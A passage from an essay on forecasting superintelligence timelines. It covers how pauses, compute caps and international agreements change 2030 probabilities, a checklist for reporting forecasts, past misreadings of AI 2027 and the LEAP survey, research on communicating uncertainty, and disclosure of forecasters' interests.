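**Compute cap.** The 70% corresponds to the one-year delay that the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated for a 15% cap. The 60% assumes that a cap halves the pace of progress from the start of 2027, so four years bring two years of progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives some support for this larger effect. In its model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of AI's time horizon. With OpenAI's spending forecasts, which already imply slower growth, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. But the model assumes there will be no software-only singularity, and most forecasts with a high probability for 2030 depend on one. The 70% is therefore more consistent with the example's baseline.

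An agreement would greatly lower the 2030 probability if it started early and held. But in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the US and China reach an agreement only in 2029. On the example's curve, a halt that began at the end of 2028 would leave the 2030 probability at about 62%.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine how long such a deal could last. In the model, two countries keep a pause only while each would have time to respond if the other secretly resumed work. Chips keep accumulating, so a cheating country could catch up with the frozen frontier in 12 months at the start of the pause, but in under 6 months two years later. This makes cheating harder to deter and the monitoring needed to deter it more expensive. In Gan's main example, the countries stop gaining from cooperation after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8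 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The inputs are illustrative, and the 12-month figure is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project.

The ranges for defection and expiry depend on what happens to the accumulated chips. The lower figures assume that research resumes at its old speed. The higher figures use the assumptions in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Under these assumptions, a company that restarted after a year could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half. If it still used half, it would work twice as fast. A 19-month halt from the end of 2027 would delay a milestone due in the summer of 2030 by only about five months. An agreement that lets chip purchases continue and then expires might therefore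 barely affect the 2030 figure. An agreement that lasted 31.8 months would leave 47–64%, even if it then collapsed.

If a pause led to an AI winter, as wolajacy expects, even a temporary agreement would have an effect closer to that of a durable halt. Cancelled data centre orders during the pause would be the sign of such a winter.

The 71% estimate comes from assuming that a catastrophe raises the chance of a one-year delay from 12% to 45%. The 67% estimate comes from assuming instead that it raises the chance of a durable halt starting at the end of 2027 by 20 points. Jurkovic sets a high bar for a federal response, advising people to lobby Washington for a pause if there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A catastrophe would also be evidence that AI had become very capable. If that evidence raised a forecaster's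 no-slowdown estimate by 3 points, it would cancel the smaller of the two effects.

If only one company pauses, a rival three months behind would limit the delay to about three months and the drop in the 2030 probability to about 1.5 percentage points. A forecaster should give one company's announcement more weight if its closest competitors join within weeks.

**A campaign that fails or backfires.** A campaign that changes nothing leaves the chance of a durable halt at 6%, so the probability returns to 69%. The backlash row assumes that the chance of a halt drops to 3% and that developers gain three months by rushing to finish before any ban. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) notes that the White House pushed back on Amodei's September essay within days, although Sam Altman and Elon Musk had quickly supported it. Verbal opposition is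 weak evidence of acceleration, so a forecaster should wait for earlier training runs or looser rules before raising the estimate.

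## Reporting the forecast to technical readers

The invented forecast used for the pause calculation gave 2030 probabilities of 76%, 73%, 71% and 67%, all from the same curve. They differ only in how slowdowns were handled, and a reader who saw just one of them could not tell which method it used. Technical readers need enough detail to recompute the number, or to replace an input they disagree with and see how the result changes.

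### The reporting checklist

| Item | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event and deadline | The milestone, whether a private system counts, and the last day that counts | Readers compare forecasts of different events |
| Date of the forecast | The day the forecaster settled on the numbers, and the latest evidence used | Readers take an August forecast as a response to November's evidence |
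| Slowdown assumption | Whether the forecast assumes no slowdown or allows for one | Readers count pauses twice or not at all |
| Full distribution | Cumulative probabilities for several dates, with a share for "never" | Readers mistake the most likely year for the median |
| Inputs and sources | The value and origin of each input, with guesses marked as guesses | Nobody can separate data from opinion |
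| Model output and final judgement | Both numbers, and the reason for any difference | Readers credit a model with a person's opinion |
| Most important inputs | The result at a low and a high value of each | People argue about inputs that hardly matter |
| What would change the forecast | Observable events, with rough sizes | Later revisions look arbitrary |

Even careful organisations sometimes define the forecast event inconsistently. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on its spring 2026 survey contains two definitions of AGI. The one in the main text, described earlier, compares AI with a professional at the 90th percentile. The one in a footnote requires AI to exceed *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. That is a much higher bar, so a reader who quotes the footnote with the panel's median date of 2050 is attaching the date to a different event. The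 word "timelines" is even less precise. Mowshowitz lists six things it can refer to, including the development of a particular system, the point after which people can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction.

An author's forecast can also be later than their model's for one milestone and earlier for another. In January 2026, Lifland's median date for the automated coder was about 1.5 years later than his model's, but his median for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) was about 1.5 years earlier. He thought the model made the later stage too slow because it left out AI's effect on chip research and the wider economy. A reader who saw only the model's dates would have overestimated the time he expected between the two milestones by about three years.

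To show which inputs matter most, a forecaster can change one at a time and leave the others alone. The earlier example with fast and slow progress reached 76% from three inputs: 60% for fast progress, and 95% or 47.5% for superintelligence by 2030 if progress was fast or slow. The low and high values here are also invented:

| Input | Low and high values | ASI by 2030, no slowdown |
|---|---|---|
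| Chance that progress is fast | 40% to 80% | 67% to 86% |
| Chance of ASI by 2030 if progress is slow | 30% to 65% | 69% to 83% |
| Chance of ASI by 2030 if progress is fast | 90% to 98% | 73% to 78% |

A reader who doubts the 95% can see from the table that changing it barely affects the forecast. The table's results depend on how widely the forecaster varies each input, so the low and high values should be about equally surprising in every row. Changing inputs one at a time also misses cases where two of them tend to be wrong together.

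### How readers misread AI 2027

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely year for AGI, but many readers took it as the expected date. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

Lifland explains how this happened in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview released in August but recorded earlier that year. When the group began drafting in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. His median had moved later by the time of publication, but moving the scenario's events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The title then drew more attention to the date than the group had expected, and some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the group's median.

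The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, and several newspapers reported it as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In its January 2026 post, the group objected that some articles implied its authors had been confident about 2027, and that several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a different kind of date from the new model. Four newspapers also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's settings by default.

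The size of the retreat depends heavily on which dates a reader compares:

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Most likely year, then Lifland's median | 2027 | January 2035 | About 7.5 years |

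The last row mixes two kinds of date and more than one person's views. The articles did something similar, but used the model's output instead of Lifland's final judgement. They correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later, and two or three years is a sizeable change in nine months. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", so reading the previous change as an admission that short timelines had been a mistake was soon out of date.

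The project accepts part of the blame, since it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It had labelled the website's graphs as Lifland's, but journalists still attributed them to Kokotajlo, the better-known author. The project then made Kokotajlo's settings the default. This is probably a better remedy than a larger label, because many people will copy whatever a page shows when it loads.

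The website's dates also came from running the model once with every input at its median, which can give a very different answer from the median of many runs. Suppose two steps must happen one after the other, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. The median for each step is 2 years, so a single run with median inputs gives 4 years. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and their median is 10. Forecasters should state whether a date comes from a single run with median inputs or is the median of many runs.

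The correction includes a graph of Kokotajlo's AGI medians since 2018, but the statements it is based on concern different events. The 2020 entry is a 50% chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030, and one from 2023 is about when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. The graph still shows the general direction of his views, but small movements in it may not reflect changes in them.

Forecasters lose track of their reasons even faster than their dates. Lifland's median for AGI moved from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and he writes that he forgets exactly why. A commenter on a copy of the AI Futures Project's post argued that the facts or ways of thinking behind a change would be more interesting than the new date. The April update was better because it listed the new data and each revised setting. A forecaster who writes two sentences of reasons at every revision will have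 a better record than any later reconstruction.

By November the group was at risk of being misunderstood in the opposite way. The title of Lifland and colleagues' update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out both their 35–65% range for TED-AI before 2028 and their assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were already treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility.

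### The LEAP panel's 23%

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel, LEAP, descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. The institute asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose "rapid" as the best match for what had happened. It reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability experts gave to the rapid scenario, although the question did not ask for that probability.

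titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, analysed the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, crediting Yarrow Bouchard with spotting it. The report's main text, one of its footnotes and the survey itself each described a different question. Someone who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance should answer them differently:

| Question | Consistent answer |
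|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? (main text) | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? (footnote) | 28–36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (survey) | About 35% |

For the footnote's question, suppose the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. If the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress is rapid, the probability is 28%.

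The survey question asks what share of a panel would choose "rapid", so the best answer depends on the scoring rule. Suppose 49 members of a 57-person panel would choose "rapid" after rapid progress, which has a 23% probability, and 11 would choose it otherwise. LEAP scores squared errors, so the best answer is the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20 people (35%). If it scored absolute errors, the best answer would be the median, 11 people (about 19%).

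The same arithmetic can be used to work back from an expert's survey answer to the expert's own probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert gave 23% as a careful answer to the survey's question. If the expert expected the panel to behave as in that example, their own probability was only about 6%. If they expected 60% of panellists to recognise rapid progress when it had occurred and 5% to report it when it had not, their own probability was 33%. The published 23% is therefore consistent with probabilities that differ by a factor of five or more.

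Few respondents are likely to have done such calculations. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Some people probably answered the simple question that the report's text implied, but we can't know how many, so no formula can recover what the experts believed.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed three passages. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. In its defence, the institute argued that it can score a prediction about the panel, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. It also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings. titotal agreed that the rest of the report stood, but recommended also asking experts for the plain probability of the rapid scenario.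 That seems right, because adding a question takes little effort and people who quote the survey mostly want the plain probability.

The 2026 survey still has a milder version of the problem. The heading above the AGI results gives 2050 as the median date but omits that the date is conditional and that it concerns what most of the panel will agree on. The text below includes both points, but journalists are more likely to quote the heading.

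### Research on communicating uncertainty

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's January post recommended more consistent language and pointed to "words of estimative probability", the title of a 1964 essay by the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent. The essay describes a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent later asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

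In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) showed people in 24 countries sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which gives words such as "likely" and "very likely" fixed numerical meanings. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numerical range next to the word in each sentence brought their interpretations closer to the panel's.

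AI companies often state forecasts in words, without giving a probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that it is unclear what probability Anthropic gives its prediction, since phrases such as "we expect" sound like more than 50% but not all of its statements read that way. Without a probability, the company's record can't be scored. "We expect" could mean 51% or 95%, and if the event doesn't happen, the first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.26 and the second gets 0.90.

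*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) addresses some forecasters' fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce readers' trust. It reports five experiments with a total of 5,780 participants, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words instead of a numerical range. However, those facts concerned the present or the past, and the ranges were narrow compared with any honest range for superintelligence.

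*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) reports the most relevant experiment on charts. Participants earned money by deciding when to leave for a bus whose arrival time was uncertain. Some saw a quantile dot plot, which shows a distribution as a fixed number of dots, each representing the same probability. Those who saw 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, 5 percentage points more than those who saw no information about uncertainty. People who saw cumulative probability curves did nearly as well, and both groups did better than people who saw written descriptions.

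Ibrekk and Morgan (1987) compared nine displays in *Graphical Communication of Uncertain Quantities to Nontechnical People* and found that a cumulative curve alone could badly mislead some readers about the mean. They recommended placing it directly above a probability density curve on the same horizontal scale, with the mean marked on both. For a forecast of superintelligence, marking the median makes more sense, because the mean may not exist.

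Most of these participants were members of the public, but there is some evidence about researchers. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) gave 120 psychology researchers and 442 students six false statements about a confidence interval. Both groups accepted more than three of them as true on average, and the researchers did little better than the students. Ibrekk and Morgan also found that a rusty knowledge of statistics didn't help.

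None of these experiments tested machine-learning researchers on AI forecasts. It would be unwise to assume that they need no help, though their mistakes may differ. The error that Hoekstra and colleagues studied is harmless for a forecaster's own distribution, because a 10th-to-90th percentile range does mean that the forecaster sees an 80% chance of the date falling inside it. The error matters more for measurements such as METR's time horizons, which come with conventional confidence intervals.

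### Choosing the format

The best default is to report one probability for use in calculations, followed by a range and its cause, such as "54%, or 43% if METR's report deserves less trust". The single probability already expresses uncertainty about whether the event will happen, but a range around it can have different causes. The 35–65% range for TED-AI is the spread between forecasters, the 3–7% range calculated from LEAP's AGI dates comes mostly from the choice of curve, and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 reflects limited test data. Readers will treat all three alike unless the forecaster explains them.

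Gould and Bostock put "126 days" in their title and "about four months" in the text. The rounded figure is the better headline because the model's uncertainty is far larger than a few days, but the exact figure is worth publishing for people who want to reproduce the run. Lifland words similar estimates more broadly, such as "about 3.5-5 months".

Heavy rounding can also make forecasts less accurate, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) found when they rounded more than 880,000 geopolitical forecasts into a few broad categories like those that intelligence agencies use. Those questions were much shorter-term than superintelligence by 2030. Whole percentages are a reasonable compromise here, provided that nobody treats the difference between 73% and 74% as meaningful. Below about 2% they become too coarse, because 0.5% and 1.4% would both round to 1%.

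**Scenario or distribution.** A scenario shows how events might lead to one another, and readers remember it. Lifland and Kokotajlo could also grade *AI 2027* early because it made many specific predictions. Grading also requires choosing a method, since their estimate of the overall pace ranged from 58% to 84% of the predicted pace depending on how they averaged the results.

Scenarios show probabilities poorly. Lifland points out in the AXRP interview that a story built from the most likely event at each step becomes too normal. If some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any month leaves it out, yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or 67%. Adding the event makes the story more realistic overall, but critics can then object that this particular version is very unlikely. A report should therefore give the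 probability distribution first, then use the scenario as an illustration and say whether its date falls early, near the middle or late in that distribution.

An interactive model lets readers test inputs, which is how a Reddit user found that the output of the *AI 2027* timelines model barely changed when given an absurd starting value. But the model's defaults and code can change after someone has quoted its results. Forecasters can avoid most of this problem by publishing a fixed chart with the forecaster's name, the date and the slowdown assumption inside the image, and linking it to a saved copy of the exact settings.

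A small table can do the work of a dot plot. In this one each dot is worth 5%, the upper row is the invented no-slowdown forecast, and the lower row is the 71% version, which keeps the delays within the Swift Centre panel's figures:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | ●●●●●●●● | ●●●● | ●● | ● | ●●●●● |
| Allowing for slowdowns | ●●●●● | ●●●●● | ●●● | ● | ●●●●●● |

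The table makes it obvious that slowdowns mostly move arrivals out of 2027 and only one dot past the deadline.

Reporting the chance that an event will happen can also leave a different impression from reporting the chance that it won't. In Oscar's example, the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2028 falls from 80% to 60%, which doubles the chance of *no* TED-AI by then from 20% to 40%. Oscar therefore suggests that work that brings benefits only after 2028 may be about twice as valuable as it would otherwise seem. Both descriptions are correct, and giving both is safer, especially when the writer wants the effect of a pause to look large or small.

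### Effects on campaigns and companies

Forecasts can quickly change what people do. On 13 November 2026, three days after the AI Futures Project's update, Jurkovic used similar dates to argue that most nontechnical people in AI safety were working on plans that would produce results too late. Jurkovic advised them to press the companies directly, or to lobby California's government, for a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. That advice could be very valuable if superintelligence is close, but if it is ten years away, campaigners may use up their money and credibility too early. Mowshowitz similarly argues that plans needing more time than 2027 allows are bad, and so are plans with no fallback if nothing dramatic happens that year.

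Early dates might also encourage a race, because investors could put in more money and governments could become more afraid of falling behind. Croxton's article about superintelligence arriving as soon as 2027 appeared in Defense One, a US news site about defence, so people who think about military competition see these forecasts too. Their exposure to the forecasts is a reason for concern, but it isn't evidence that anyone has sped up because of one. Keeping independent forecasts private would do little to slow the AI companies, which have internal models and data that outsiders lack, and it would leave voters and legislators less informed.

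A forecaster can partly allow for the effect of publication. A no-slowdown forecast isn't wrong merely because it helped to bring about a pause, though it could still be too late if it provoked a race. An unconditional forecast should include the reaction to itself. Suppose the probability would be 80% if nobody saw the forecast, and each 10 points in the published figure r provokes enough pacing to lower the true probability by 1 point. The forecaster should then publish the number that remains correct after people react to it:

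r = 80% − 0.1 × r, which gives r = 73%

The strength of the reaction is an invented figure, and nobody has a good way to measure it. Forecasters should never adjust a forecast to produce the reaction they want, because readers who find out will have good reason to ignore the next one.

### Disclosing interests

The people who know most about AI timelines usually have a stake in them. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts and also argues for a slowdown, and early dates make its case more urgent. Early dates can also help an AI company raise money, though the same company may prefer to sound less alarming to a regulator.

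A forecast isn't wrong just because the forecaster has an interest in it. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their medians later during 2025, even though this made their warning look less urgent, and that is better evidence of good faith than any statement about their motives. Less obvious influences are also worth disclosing. In 2021 Lifland discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them or selected for holding them. By mid-2024 his median had moved earlier, to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

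Advocates should state which policies they support, who pays them, and whether they saw the results before settling on the inputs. Oscar's post is a good model in that Oscar names the funder that commissioned the panel, separates the funder's views from the forecasters', links to each forecaster's reasons, and explains the method in a note. Companies should also state whether their forecasters own shares or options, what evidence the company is withholding, and whether any outsider has seen it. Outside access matters because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind the estimate that has changed forecasts most.

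Disclosure can't replace the rest of the checklist, because readers who know that the author wants a pause still need inputs they can change to test whether 76% is too high.

### A one-sentence forecast rewritten

Forecasts are often written like this invented example: "Experts say superintelligence is likely by 2030 unless campaigners win a pause." It doesn't specify who the experts are, what counts as superintelligence, the exact deadline or when the forecast was made. "Likely" could mean 55% or 95%. The sentence also implies that any pause would prevent superintelligence by 2030, but a short one would hardly change the probability.

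The version below uses the invented curve from the pause calculation, so its numbers only illustrate the form:

> This forecast dates from 10 December 2026. The event is that an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks exists on or before 31 December 2030, even if its developer keeps it private. If nobody deliberately slows AI development, the probability is 76%. It is 40% by the end of 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 and 70% by the end of 2029. The remaining 24% covers later dates and never. Allowing for possible slowdowns, the 2030 probability is 71%, and the median date moves from mid-2028 to the start of 2029. This assumes a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more, which is a Swift Centre panel's figure for a slightly earlier milestone. The 19% includes a 4% chance of a halt that lasts past 2030, which is the forecaster's guess. The 2030 probability would be 70%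 if a pause caused exactly one year of delay, and about 7% if a halt began now and held. A simulation gave 82% with no slowdown, and the forecaster subtracted 6 points for possible errors in the model. The most important input is a 60% chance of fast progress, based mainly on METR's report on Anthropic. If that chance were 40%, the no-slowdown figure would be 67%, and if it were 80%, the figure would be 86%. Evidence of a similar acceleration at a second company would raise the forecast, and a binding cap on research computing from early 2027 would lower it to 60–70%. The forecaster supports a pause and owns no shares in AI companies.

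A one-sentence summary should include the forecast's date, both probabilities and the condition on the first: "In December 2026, one forecaster estimated a 76% chance that superintelligence would exist by the end of 2030 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development, and a 71% chance allowing for possible slowdowns."
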